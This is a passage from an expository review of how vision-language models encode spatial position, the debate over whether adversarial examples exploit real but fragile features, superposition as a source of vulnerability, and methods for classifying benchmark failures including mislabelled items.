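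Kelly Cui and colleagues also tested whether the language model can work out the order without order information from the encoder. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square alone in the middle of a picture, and the background tokens with those of an empty picture. Accuracy in Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 100% to 60%, still well above the 33% expected from guessing. Object patching now did change the answer, but only in layers 11 to 20. The language model therefore seems to build an order code in those layers, presumably from the tokens' places in the sequence. The two mechanisms in the paper's title are the dominant code from the vision encoder, which is spread across the picture, and this weaker code, which the language model builds on the objects' tokens.

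Pixtral is an exception. Strip patching worked only in layers 8 to 17 of its language model, the same layers where its own order code appears, so the vision encoder seems to contribute little. This may be why Pixtral did so badly on these simple pictures.

### Correcting errors by strengthening order

If the encoder's order code determines the answer, strengthening it might correct some misreadings. Kelly Cui and colleagues added the directions learned by their probes to every visual token of ordinary photographs from the COCO-spatial collection. This corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors, compared with 13.1% for random directions. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 40.2% and 9.6%.

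These rates are upper limits, because the team chose the best strength separately for each photograph. When they fixed the strength in advance and tested it on new errors, the advantage over random directions was smaller. Qwen2-VL-2B corrected 10 of 31 left-right errors with the order directions and 5 with random ones, while Gemma corrected 9 of 41 with the order directions and 7 with random ones. The results were better on combined What'sUp photographs, where the order directions corrected 15 of 33 errors in Qwen2-VL-2B and random directions corrected none.

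It is also unclear why the method works. The published formula makes the same addition to every visual token, wherever it is in the image, so the addition can't itself mark one object as left and another as right. It may make later layers respond more to order information already there. The team found that directions learned from left-right arrangements corrected up-down errors almost as well as those learned from up-down arrangements (33% and 35%). They interpret this as a sign of a shared order code, but it would also fit a general increase in later layers' response to order information.

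### Locations attached to words

The model still has to connect these positions with the words "red square" and "blue one". In January 2026, Kang, Chen and colleagues proposed in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* that the model adds a location code, called a spatial ID, to the activity for each object's word. They ran models on photographs and their mirror images and swapped parts of the activity between the runs. The answer reversed when they swapped the visual tokens in early layers, the text tokens in later layers, or only the words for the objects in a narrow band of middle layers.

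To extract the IDs, the team placed computer-generated objects at 16 positions on a 4 by 4 grid and recorded the activity for the object's word in a simple question about it. The spatial ID for column i and row j is

Δ(i, j) = average over objects of [φ(object at i, j) − mean of φ(object) over all positions]

where φ is the activity for the word. Suppose the activity for "square" is (5, 2) when the square is on the left and (7, 2) when it is on the right. The mean is (6, 2), so the IDs are (−1, 0) and (1, 0). If the activity for "cup" is (1, 8) on the left and (3, 8) on the right, its IDs are the same. The subtraction removes what is particular to the object and leaves what is common to the location.

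In the models shown in the paper, the IDs formed a grid roughly like that of the positions. Kang and colleagues then changed the IDs in 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters to push each answer towards its opposite. This reversed a median of 64.6% of answers on COCO-spatial, compared with 29.5% for random changes of the same size. The difference is good evidence that the IDs affect the answer. But since random changes also reversed many answers, some of the targeted reversals may come from disrupting the model.

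Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, replaced the visual tokens in three VLMs with those from a picture in which the two objects had swapped places. The location codes at the objects' words in the question shifted to match, and the answer often reversed. Changing only these codes reversed up to 75% of answers in LLaVA-1.6, 94% in InternVL3.5-8B and 88% in Pixtral. Random changes of the same size had much weaker effects. Similar codes appeared when the model was given a written description of the scene instead of a picture, so they aren't purely visual.

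A model that locates both objects correctly must also track which one the question is about, because "Is red left of blue?" and "Is blue left of red?" have opposite answers. Song and colleagues compared the activity for an object's word when the question was about that object's location and when the object was only a reference point. After averaging over two wordings that mentioned the objects in opposite orders, they found a consistent difference, a role direction. Weakening it made the models less likely to prefer the right answer. Strengthening it improved their consistency on pairs of reversed questions about What'sUp photographs by 0.5 to 3.3 points, a small gain that required no training.

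### Where the accounts agree and conflict

Together, these results suggest that the encoder's position code gives information about order to visual tokens across the picture. The language model then seems to attach locations to the words "red" and "blue", use the question to identify the reference object, and pass "left" or "right" to the final token. Kang and colleagues found further support for the first step, since a linear formula could predict most of the variation in spatial IDs from the position codes.

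The accounts differ on when the model stops using the image. In experiments by Kang's team, swapping visual tokens had no effect after the middle layers. In experiments by Kelly Cui's team, strip patching in Qwen2-VL-7B worked until layer 24 of 28. The different questions they asked may explain this. Answering "Left or right?" takes only the two locations, which the model can attach to words early on. To give the colour of the left-hand square, the model must first find the location and then get the colour from there. Asking both questions about the same pictures, in the same model, would test this explanation.

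Studies also disagree about how useful the language model's own order code is. Kelly Cui's team found accuracies of 57% to 62% on the squares after removing the encoder's order information from three of their models, with chance at 33%. When Enhao Cui's team removed the column information from the encoder's position code, accuracy on left-right questions fell to 48–50%, which is chance for two options. On the few questions that the models still answered consistently, reversing both the order and the numbering of the visual tokens changed about 30% of answers, so the language model's code may have had some influence. The studies used different models and removal methods, and photographs are much harder than three squares on an empty background.

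None of these studies traced a single change from the encoder through to the answer. An experimenter could mirror the encoder's position code and check whether the location codes at "red" and "blue" change sides. If they do, the experimenter could then restore the original codes at those two words only. If the information reaches the final token through those words, the original answer should return. If the original answer doesn't return, the model probably has another route from the visual tokens to the answer. Another useful experiment would check whether large encoders have the attention gradient that the small CLIP-style models learned.

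### Three sources of a spatial misreading

Suppose a red square is to the left of a blue one, but a model answers that it is to the right. The encoder may not have encoded the squares' positions. It may have encoded them, but the language model linked the red square's position to the word "blue". Or the language model may have linked each color word to the correct position but failed to use the positions correctly, perhaps because it confused the square being located with the one it is compared to, or because it is biased toward the word "right".

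| Source of the error | What the visual tokens contain | Locations at the words | Intervention that should correct the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position never encoded | No readable order | No reliable difference | Insert visual tokens from a similar picture, with the squares in the same order, that the model reads correctly |
| Position bound to the wrong object | Red left, blue right | Red right, blue left | Exchange the location codes of the two words |
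| Correct code not used | Red left, blue right | Red left, blue right | Strengthen the role direction, or change later activity that favours the word "right" |

The tester needs to read the codes before changing anything, because the same change can correct the answer for different reasons. New visual tokens could also correct a binding error by making the two squares easier to tell apart. If the model has the right locations but confuses the roles, swapping the locations would produce the right answer by adding a second error that cancels the first.

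A simpler check is to swap the two objects in the question. Enhao Cui and colleagues did this for three models and found that in 64% to 93% of errors, the model gave the same relation both times. This suggests that the model isn't comparing the two objects properly, but it doesn't show why. A model biased towards "left" would do this, and so would one that ignored the reference object and answered according to which half of the image the other object was in.

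A preference for certain answers probably causes many of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's errors, since 93% of its wrong left-right answers matched its answers to a blank grey image. There is also some evidence that its vision encoder provides information that the language model doesn't use well. SpatialLadder is a version of this model with extra training on spatial tasks, and combining its language model with the original vision encoder preserved the whole improvement in accuracy.

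Kang and colleagues reached a different diagnosis for two other models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B. When these models were wrong, the location codes at the objects' words also tended to be wrong, so the language model was probably using the information it had received. They then blurred parts of the photographs. Compared with blurring other places, blurring the object had less effect when LLaVA was wrong than when it was correct, which suggests that the encoder had failed to find the object. They saw no such difference in Llama and suspect that its errors arise in the step that attaches locations to words. They describe these conclusions as preliminary, and the evidence is correlational. To confirm them, they would have to show that inserting better visual tokens corrects LLaVA's errors and that correcting the location codes is enough to fix Llama's.

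### Height used for distance

A model can also encode a position correctly and bind it to the right object, but then use it to answer a different question, such as how far away the object is. In many photographs, things higher in the image are farther away. Enhao Cui and colleagues tested whether VLMs rely on this rule by mirroring the encoder's row numbers and asking which of two objects was closer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this changed 51% of the answers that had followed the rule and 17% of those that had gone against it. Mirroring the column numbers instead changed 16% of the answers that had followed the rule and 28% of those that had gone against it. Randomly scrambling the row numbers changed fewer answers than mirroring them but pushed answers in the same direction. The result therefore shows that the rule depends on an intact code for height, but not that mirroring the code reverses the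 rule.

The model followed the rule that objects higher in the image are farther away on 84.9% of the benchmark's clear cases, and the rule was correct equally often. Height is therefore a reasonable cue for distance in such photographs, but it also predicts the model's errors when a nearer object appears higher up. The evidence for a general rule is limited because the effect was weaker in the 3B model and did not appear on another benchmark.

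## Judging whether a code is signal or artefact

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rule that higher objects are farther away is easy to judge, because people can check it against the photographs. But networks also respond to patterns that people can't see. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes how researchers added faint, computed noise to a photograph of a panda. People saw no difference, but a network labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. By intervening inside the network, researchers could show that its answer depends on the noise, but not whether the noise has anything to do with gibbons.

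Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks making such errors are often responding to real patterns in the data that are invisible to people and easy to disturb. Many researchers had at first taken the errors as a sign that networks had fitted random quirks of their training images.

### Useful patterns that break easily

Ilyas and colleagues treat a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number. For two categories, with the label y equal to +1 or −1, they define two properties:

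useful: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

robustly useful: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

E is the average over images, and δ is any change within a fixed small size. A non-robust feature is useful, but not when someone chooses δ to work against it.

Suppose a network has to tell cats from dogs and can use ear shape or a faint pattern in the fur. Ear shape averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, so it is right 84% of the time. The faint pattern averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so it is right 98% of the time. If both measurements shift by 0.2 towards the wrong animal, ear shape is still right 79% of the time, but the faint pattern is right only 2% of the time. Training for accuracy alone favours the faint pattern. The pattern counts as fragile only because people consider a shift of 0.2 too small to matter, which is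 why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial images a human phenomenon.

### Training on labels that look wrong

To test whether such features exist in real photographs, the team used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups many ImageNet categories into nine kinds of animal. They trained a network normally, then altered each training photograph very slightly so that the network assigned it to a different target category, and relabelled the photograph with that target. The new labels looked wrong to a person.

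The team chose the targets either at random or by a fixed rule that moved each category to the next on the list, so that every cat might be labelled "deer". They trained a new network on the relabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
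| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, targets set by the rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret than the Restricted ImageNet results, because guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The right baseline for Restricted ImageNet is less obvious, because more than half of the original categories are dogs. The networks trained on altered CIFAR-10 pictures also scored 55% (random targets) and 44% (fixed rule) on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set.

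The fixed rule is the more convincing test. A network that learned what cats look like to people would call an ordinary cat a "deer". The new network gave such shifted answers to only 16.2% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs. When the team repeated the procedure as a control, with a first network trained to resist slight changes, the new network gave shifted answers 65.5% of the time and correct ones 5.8%, so it had learned mostly from the visible content.

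Ilyas and colleagues conclude from these results that the fragile patterns are real. The test photographs were unaltered, so the new network must have classified them using something it learned from the altered pictures. Under the fixed rule, the visible content of those pictures would have led it to the wrong answers. The slight changes must therefore have contained something that also occurs in ordinary photographs of the target category, and the first network must have been responding to it.

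This is a strong argument that the patterns predict the labels, but it doesn't show that they are features of the animals themselves. A pattern might come from how people photograph deer or how someone compressed the files, and still predict "deer" throughout a collection.

### Training without the fragile patterns

In the opposite experiment, the team tried to remove the fragile features from the training pictures. Using a network trained to resist slight changes, they built a new picture for each CIFAR-10 photograph. They started with an unrelated photograph and adjusted it until the network's last layer of activity nearly matched its activity for the original. The new picture kept the features that the resistant network used. Its other features came from the unrelated photograph, so they had no consistent connection with the label.

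The team then trained a network on the new pictures in the ordinary way. For comparison, they built a second set of pictures using an ordinary network instead of the resistant one.

| Training | Ordinary test photographs | After smaller adversarial changes | After larger adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on ordinary photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training on pictures built with the resistant network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
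| Ordinary training on pictures built with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Training to resist changes, on ordinary photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Ordinary training produced some resistance once the pictures were different, so the training method alone can't explain the vulnerability. The data matter too.

Most of the fall from 95.25% to 85.40% probably comes from the way the team built the pictures rather than from the missing features, because accuracy also fell, to 87.68%, on the comparison set. The relabelling experiment is much better evidence that the fragile features are useful.

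### The replies in *Distill*

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several replies to the paper, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered each of them in *Discussion and Author Responses*.

Gabriel Goh pointed out that a robust, visible feature could leak into the pictures with random targets. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the alteration can move it by 0.1 towards the target. With "cat" as +1 and "dog" as −1, the label times the feature is:

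| Picture | Target | Random targets | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | 1.1 | Never occurs |
| Cat | Dog | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Dog | Cat | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Dog | Dog | 1.1 | Never occurs |
| Average | | 0.1 | −0.9 |

With random targets, the average is slightly above zero, so a network could learn a little about ordinary cats from the visible feature. Under the fixed rule, the same feature clearly points to the wrong class. Engstrom and colleagues say they designed the fixed rule largely for this reason. The rule answers the objection well, although leakage may still account for some of the 63.3% for random targets.

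Eric Wallace raised a different kind of leakage. The new labels came from a network trained on correct ones, so the second network might have learned what the first one knew through those labels. He showed that networks can also learn from another network's ordinary mistakes. A mediocre network might call a horse on grass a "frog" because many frog pictures have green backgrounds. A new network trained on that label could learn to associate green with frogs, which would help it on real frog pictures.

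Engstrom and colleagues accept that the second network learns the first one's features, and say that this is their own hypothesis. It couldn't have learned the first network's weights directly, because the experiment also works when the two have different architectures. The inherited features must also be useful on ordinary photographs, or the second network would have failed to classify those photographs. Wallace's reply helps explain the result without undermining it. The second network learned useful patterns that the first had already found, rather than discovering something in meaningless pictures.

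Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that are just bugs. They fooled the network they targeted but not other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. He also built a simple dataset on which networks became vulnerable only if some labels were wrong or the networks overfitted. Engstrom and colleagues agree that such cases exist and say they never meant to claim otherwise. They claim that fixing bugs won't remove every adversarial image, because some exploit useful features. A tester who finds an adversarial image therefore can't assume whether it is a bug or exploits a useful feature.

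Another reply treated adversarial images as an extreme case of distribution shift, which breaks the superficial regularities that networks rely on. Networks can correctly classify about half of ImageNet's test photographs when only fine detail remains and the pictures look plain grey to people. Training a network to resist small adversarial changes can also make it less accurate in other conditions. On foggy photographs, it reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. A feature is therefore robust only to particular changes. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that researchers should study a wider range of changes.

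### Labels that people can guess

People can perceive some of the patterns that fool networks. In a 2019 study by Zhou and Firestone, people looked at adversarial images and chose which of several labels a machine would have given them. Buckner reports that they picked the machine's label well above chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks have learned what pictures look like, but that nobody trained them to distinguish this from what the pictures show. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one.

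This result helps explain nonsense images with visible patterns, such as a texture that a network labels with the name of an object. It is weaker evidence about changes too faint to see, like the noise on the panda. Choosing from a short list is also easier than naming the object unprompted, so what people see as similar may overlap only slightly with what the network treats as similar. Still, the result is a good reason not to call a code alien just because its label is wrong.

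### Artefacts

Buckner argues that a pattern can be an artefact instead of signal or noise. An artefact is a systematic, reproducible pattern produced when an instrument interacts with what it measures. People debating Ilyas's results often assume that signal and noise are the only two options.

The Doppler effect is a familiar example. Suppose a train with a 400 hertz horn travels at a tenth of the speed of sound. Someone beside the track hears about 444 hertz as the train approaches and 364 as it moves away. A listener who knows that the train's motion causes this change can use it to calculate the train's speed, while one who doesn't might conclude that the horn itself changed pitch.

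The Gibbs overshoot is closer to what happens in a network. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves of different frequencies, which works badly at a sudden jump. For a signal that jumps from −1 to +1 and back at regular intervals, the approximation with N waves is

S(x) = (4/π) [sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + … + (sin (2N − 1)x)/(2N − 1)]

Just after the jump, the sum rises too high:

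| Number of waves | Highest value | Overshoot as a share of the jump | Distance of the peak from the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.182 | 9.1% | 1/20 of a cycle |
| 125 | 1.179 | 8.9% | 1/500 of a cycle |

Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump, but its height stays near 9% for any finite number of waves. The overshoot is therefore excellent for locating the jump but unreliable for estimating the signal's value there. In Buckner's example of a heart recording, the overshoot might help someone time the beats, but using it to set a pacemaker's voltage could lead to a serious mistake.

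Ilyas's experiments are good evidence that at least some fragile features aren't noise, but they can't rule out artefacts in this sense, because artefacts can also help predict the correct label. If two networks process photographs in similar ways, ordinary pictures of deer may produce the same artefact in both, and a network that learned to use it would be good at recognising deer in new pictures.

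Buckner also warns against dismissing a pattern because people can't see it. Some birds have four kinds of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that most people can't. These contrasts are real and may matter when the birds choose a mate.

### Green and grue

Success on past images can't settle whether a pattern is real. The philosopher Nelson Goodman explained why with an invented word, "grue". Something is grue if it is green before a certain time t, or blue after it. If t is in the future, every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green". The two claims differ only about emeralds after t.

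Someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would have to define "green" using a date, as grue before t and bleen afterwards, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to reject it. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" because it is entrenched in their practice. W. V. Quine added that evolution had shaped people to notice features that helped their ancestors survive, which gives some reason to trust those features.

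Buckner argues that this gives people no reason to trust *only* those features. A network may have learned others that predict just as well or better, and Quine himself expected mature sciences to move beyond our natural sense of similarity. So a feature's seeming strange to people is weak evidence against it.

Ordinary test sets have the same problem. If a network has learned to read thickness as length, more drawings like those it was trained on will confirm both "this code tracks length" and "this code tracks thickness", just as emeralds examined before t confirm both colours. Only drawings that vary length and thickness separately can show which claim is right.

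### Features that share directions

Since 2025, several studies have offered a more specific explanation of where fragile patterns come from. A network may need to represent many more features than a layer has dimensions. It can do this by giving them directions that overlap slightly, an arrangement known as superposition. Let aᵢ be the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, with every direction of length 1. A readout for feature j then gets

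aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every other feature i

Interference is the sum of the false readings that other features add to a feature because they overlap with it. It is usually small because most features are absent from any one picture. Suppose the feature "gibbon" overlaps with each of 100 other features by 0.1, and the network ignores readings below 0.3. A normal photograph contains two of those features at strength 1, which gives a false gibbon reading of 0.2, below the threshold. But a change that adds 0.05 to the strength of all 100 features gives a false reading of 0.5, and the network detects a gibbon.

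*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this in small networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 units and reconstruct them. When the features were made rarer, the networks packed in more of them and became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. With one type of attack, the correlation between packing and vulnerability was about 0.99. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced the packing. The relationship had exceptions, though. Vulnerability dropped when pairs of features pointed in opposite directions, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as how many are packed in.

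The evidence from ResNet18, a full-sized image classifier, is less direct. Gorton and Lewis could not change the packing in it, so they compared versions trained to resist attacks of different strengths. They used sparse autoencoders, add-on networks that rebuild a layer's activity from a limited number of features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of more resistant networks more accurately, which suggests less packing. In the last stage of the network, adversarial images activated an average of 351 features, against 126 for ordinary images. This difference fits the account, but it would be more convincing with a comparison to images given equally large random changes.

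Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out what the most effective change should look like in a simple linear network. To push the answer from "cat" to "deer", the change to each feature i should be proportional to

vᵢ · (v_deer − v_cat)

Suppose a layer has two dimensions, with "cat" at (1, 0), "deer" at (0, 1) and "boat" at (−0.8, −0.6). The most effective change from "cat" to "deer" subtracts one unit of cat and adds one unit of deer and 0.2 units of boat. Boat is irrelevant to the choice and is included only because it shares the two dimensions with cat and deer. If "boat" had a third dimension to itself, the change would include no boat.

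In small networks, attacks found by computer search closely matched this prediction, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with about 0 for random changes. The team also found signs of the predicted structure in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and other collections. The September 2026 review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that the formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of vulnerability, because it applies to any such linear network, even one that gives each feature its own dimension. Only the contributions from unrelated features, like the boat, depend on packing.

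*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), however, reports findings that contradict the hypothesis that more superposition always means more vulnerability. On simple tasks with plenty of capacity, networks can gain robustness by using more features. Stevinson and colleagues themselves say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, which allows for the bugs Nakkiran describes.

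If the account is even partly right, a code can be part signal and part artefact. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the slight changes in Ilyas's relabelled pictures contain interfering combinations of useful features. The share that belongs to deer would help a new network recognise ordinary deer, which would explain the 43.7%. The share that belongs to boats would be an artefact of how the first network stores its features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects the two accounts in another way. Training for resistance made networks drop features, especially those that interfered most with others, and fewer features need less packing.

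### Three tests of a principled code

A code can fail to be principled in several ways, and each suggests a test.

If a code reflects only random quirks of the training images, it won't help on new ones. The tester can remove the code and see whether accuracy on unseen ordinary images falls more than it does after removing an equal amount elsewhere. The images should come from more than one collection, in case the code depends on something specific to one, such as its camera or file format.

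A code can be predictive and still be an artefact, so the tester also needs to explain where the code came from, specifically enough to say what would change it. For example, early image-generating networks often produced faint chequerboard patterns. Buckner recounts that researchers traced these to the step size in one of the networks' operations, together with properties of the data, and reduced them by changing the operation. For a code learned from data, the equivalent test is to retrain the network on data without the supposed cause.

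The explanation should then predict which new images the code will misread, in which direction and by how much. The Gibbs overshoot meets this test easily, since anyone can calculate where it will occur and how high it will be. Adversarial images need more care, because if someone searches for a change until the network fails, the failure is a result of the search and doesn't confirm anything about the code. Stevinson's team avoided this problem by deriving the best change from the network's geometry and then comparing it with what the search found.

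| Code | Helps on unseen ordinary images | Origin explained | Failures predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness used for length | No | Yes, by the faulty drawings | Yes |
| Height used for distance in Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes, correct in 84.9% of one benchmark's clear cases | Plausibly, by how photographs show the ground | Partly, when the nearer object is higher up |
| Fragile features in CIFAR-10 | Yes, 43.7% accuracy with the visible content pointing the wrong way | Partly, by the data and superposition | Closely in small networks, less so in large ones |

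Superposition does surprisingly well on these tests. Packing lets a network use more features on ordinary pictures but causes errors on rare combinations, much as a prior for slow speeds is useful overall but causes errors on fast, faint patterns. The general scheme could therefore be principled even though the contribution from boats is an artefact. Labelling a panda as a gibbon is still an error, and a network that an attacker can fool this way may still be unsafe to use.

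### Whether agreement between architectures should count

When no single method is fully reliable, researchers often use several and trust the results those methods share. Buckner recommends this for networks too. If a feature appears in networks with different designs, it is less likely to be an artefact of one design.

Ilyas's team found some support for this idea when they trained five architectures on the relabelled pictures made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that did best on ordinary photographs were also fooled most often by the ResNet's adversarial images, as expected if they had learned the same useful features as the ResNet. Nakkiran's bugs, by contrast, did not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing from them.

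Superposition makes agreement between models weaker evidence that a code is signal. Stevinson and colleagues found that the share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. Correlations in the training data influence those arrangements, so networks trained on similar pictures can end up with the same interference. The same artefact can therefore appear in networks with different architectures. Similarly, anyone who approximates a jump with a limited number of waves gets the Gibbs overshoot, so a second person getting the same bump doesn't confirm that it is in the signal.

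Agreement between networks is stronger evidence that a code is signal when the networks differ in whatever might have produced the artefact. If the suspected cause is packing, the tester should compare narrow networks with much wider ones. Disagreement is also hard to interpret because, as Engstrom and colleagues note, some architectures may be unable to learn a useful feature that others can.

The Müller-Lyer figure could be used to test whether a consistent error is an artefact. Suppose a vision transformer overestimates the line with the tails, and a tester suspects the cause is that the tails often share a patch with the end of the line. The tester could train otherwise identical networks with patches of 8, 16 and 32 pixels. If the overestimate grows with patch size, the error is probably an artefact of cutting up the image. If it stays the same, and also appears in a convolutional network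 that has no patches, the tester should look for the cause in the training pictures. Finding the same error in five other transformers with 16-pixel patches would add little evidence, because they would all cut up the image in the same way.

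## Classifying failures on a benchmark

A benchmark can produce hundreds of wrong answers, too many to explain each one by retraining a network at three patch sizes. It makes sense to start with simple checks that account for many failures and keep the more demanding experiments for the rest. For these checks, the tester needs the failed picture, its reversed image, a control without the inducer, and a few versions in which the property really differs.

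### Six questions in order

| Question | Test on the Müller-Lyer lines | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Are the key and the question sound? | Measure the lines, and check whether the question is about their length or their appearance | If not, the item is faulty |
| 2. Can the model resolve the property in a control? | Remove the fins and make one line longer | If not, the model may have reached a limit of resolution |
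| 3. Does the answer follow the reversed image? | Exchange the fins | If so, a fixed answer can't be the whole cause |
| 4. Do controls draw the same answer? | Show plain lines, then lines with fins that really differ | The same answer to everything suggests response bias, and the same answer only to lookalikes suggests recall |
| 5. Does a proposed code predict new failures? | Predict how the answer will change as the tails grow, then test it | If not, the failure is unexplained |
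| 6. Does an intervention confirm the code? | Change the activity that represents length | If not, the failure is unexplained |

Answering Question 2 requires testing differences of several sizes. If a model calls two plain lines equal when one is 3% longer, the difference may be too small for it to detect. If it still calls them equal when one is twice as long, it is probably biased towards answering "same".

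An answer that follows the reversed image can still come from a learned description, such as "the line with the tails looks longer". Questions 5 and 6 are there partly to catch this. The answers lead to seven classes:

| Class | What the tester has found |
|---|---|
| Faulty item | The key is wrong, several answers are right, or the key belongs to a different question |
| Limit of resolution | The model also fails on controls, but succeeds when the difference is larger |
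| Response bias | The model favours a word, a position or "yes" whatever the picture shows |
| Recall | The answer fits a familiar figure, and the model repeats it for lookalikes where it is wrong |
| Shortcut | The answer follows a cue that fails on ordinary images once the cue and the property vary separately |
| Principled code misapplied | The answer follows from a code that works on ordinary images, and an intervention confirms this |
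| Unexplained | No class fits, or two fit equally well |

Shortcuts and principled codes both predict new failures, so the tester has to distinguish them by applying the tests for signal and artefact to ordinary images. The distinction isn't always clear. For example, the rule that higher objects are farther away is usually right, but the evidence that Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses it did not hold on a second benchmark.

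Most of these tests come from published work. Reviews of ImageNet's labels check the answer key first, VI-Probe has controls with real differences, and Watanabe's instruction ladder includes reversed images. The interventions are like those that Lepori and colleagues used on "same" and "different". The procedure adds the order of the tests and classifies failures as "unexplained" by default. It also requires that a code predict new failures and pass an intervention test to count as principled.

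A set of failures can have several causes. Suppose a model misses 40 of 100 altered pictures with fins and 15 of the 100 matched controls. If it misses the same 15 differences in both sets, limited resolution is enough to explain those, and the other 25 failures need another cause. If the model answers "yes" to two opposite questions about 10 of the 25, response bias is likely in those 10, which leaves 15 to explain. The tester should report these counts instead of assigning all the failures to a single class. Causes can also combine in one picture, since memory is more likely to determine the answer when a difference is hard to see.

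### Wrong keys among the failures

A few wrong answer keys can account for many of a model's apparent failures. Suppose 5% of the keys on a 1,000-item benchmark are wrong, and a model reads 90% of the pictures correctly. It makes 100 real errors, but 45 of its correct answers are also marked wrong, so nearly a third of its apparent failures are correct readings. A model that reads 98% of the pictures correctly makes 20 real errors and has 49 correct answers marked wrong, which raises the share to about 70%.

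In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large vision transformer made on 20,000 ImageNet test photographs. A panel of five examined the pictures and debated any disagreements. To check one answer of "taxi", they identified the city from a bridge in the background and then looked up that city's taxis. In 298 of the 676 cases (44%), the model's answer was correct or unclear, or the original label was wrong or problematic.

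The panel sorted the other 378 mistakes into four categories:

| Category | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion of two similar classes | A wall clock called a sundial | 64.0% |
| Object with no label of its own | A chinchilla called a hamster | 14.3% |
| Spurious correlation | A desk with a screen and a mouse called a desktop computer, with no computer in view | 13.8% |
| Untypical example of its class | A stove called a hamper | 7.9% |

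They judged 40.7% of the 378 to be major, meaning that the answer would be obviously wrong to a person who understood the labels.

These categories describe how the wrong label relates to the picture, not necessarily why the model chose it. A model could confuse two dog breeds because it can't distinguish their coats or because it learned from mislabelled photographs. Vasudevan and colleagues looked for causes in the training data. When a model wrongly answered "dishwasher", eight of the ten most similar training pictures showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view. This suggests that the model used the dishes as a shortcut, which a tester could check by removing them from the failed picture.

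Sorting errors by hand is slow, so Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) automated the process in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* and applied it to 962 models. Their program checks each error against possible causes, from the mildest to the most severe, and assigns the first that fits. Errors that fit none count as severe failures. More accurate models had a smaller share of severe failures. The fixed order makes models easy to compare, but it hides when an error has more than one cause. The program also identifies spurious correlations by how often two classes occur together, without testing whether the model's answer depends on the second object.

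Checking only the failures introduces a bias. Nobody reviews an answer that matches a wrong key, so corrections mostly raise the model's score. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, avoided this by relabelling all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

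The new labels raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.54% to 77.64%, but raised the accuracy of EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's own labels, only from 91.33% to 91.38%. Part of GPT-5.4's gain comes from more lenient scoring, since any valid label now counts. The same leniency applied to EVA-02, which probably gained less because it had learned the habits of the original labellers. Faulty items can therefore distort comparisons between models as well as lower their scores.

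Benchmarks made of difficult pictures are especially likely to contain wrong labels. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one kind of network had misclassified with high confidence. To estimate its rate of label errors, Volkov and colleagues took the images on which two very different models agreed and counted how often the benchmark's label contradicted them. The rate was 14.80%, compared with 2.57% for the same classes in ImageNet. The two models may sometimes share a mistake, but a search for failures will also collect mislabelled pictures, because a model that classifies them correctly is marked wrong. An illusion benchmark built by keeping the pictures that models get wrong is likely to have the same problem.

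### Three schemes for illusions

ImageNet's categories aren't much help with pictures built to mislead. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides failures on such pictures into two main types. A "language hallucination" comes from the model's prior knowledge, while a "visual illusion" is any misreading of the image, whether or not people misread it too.

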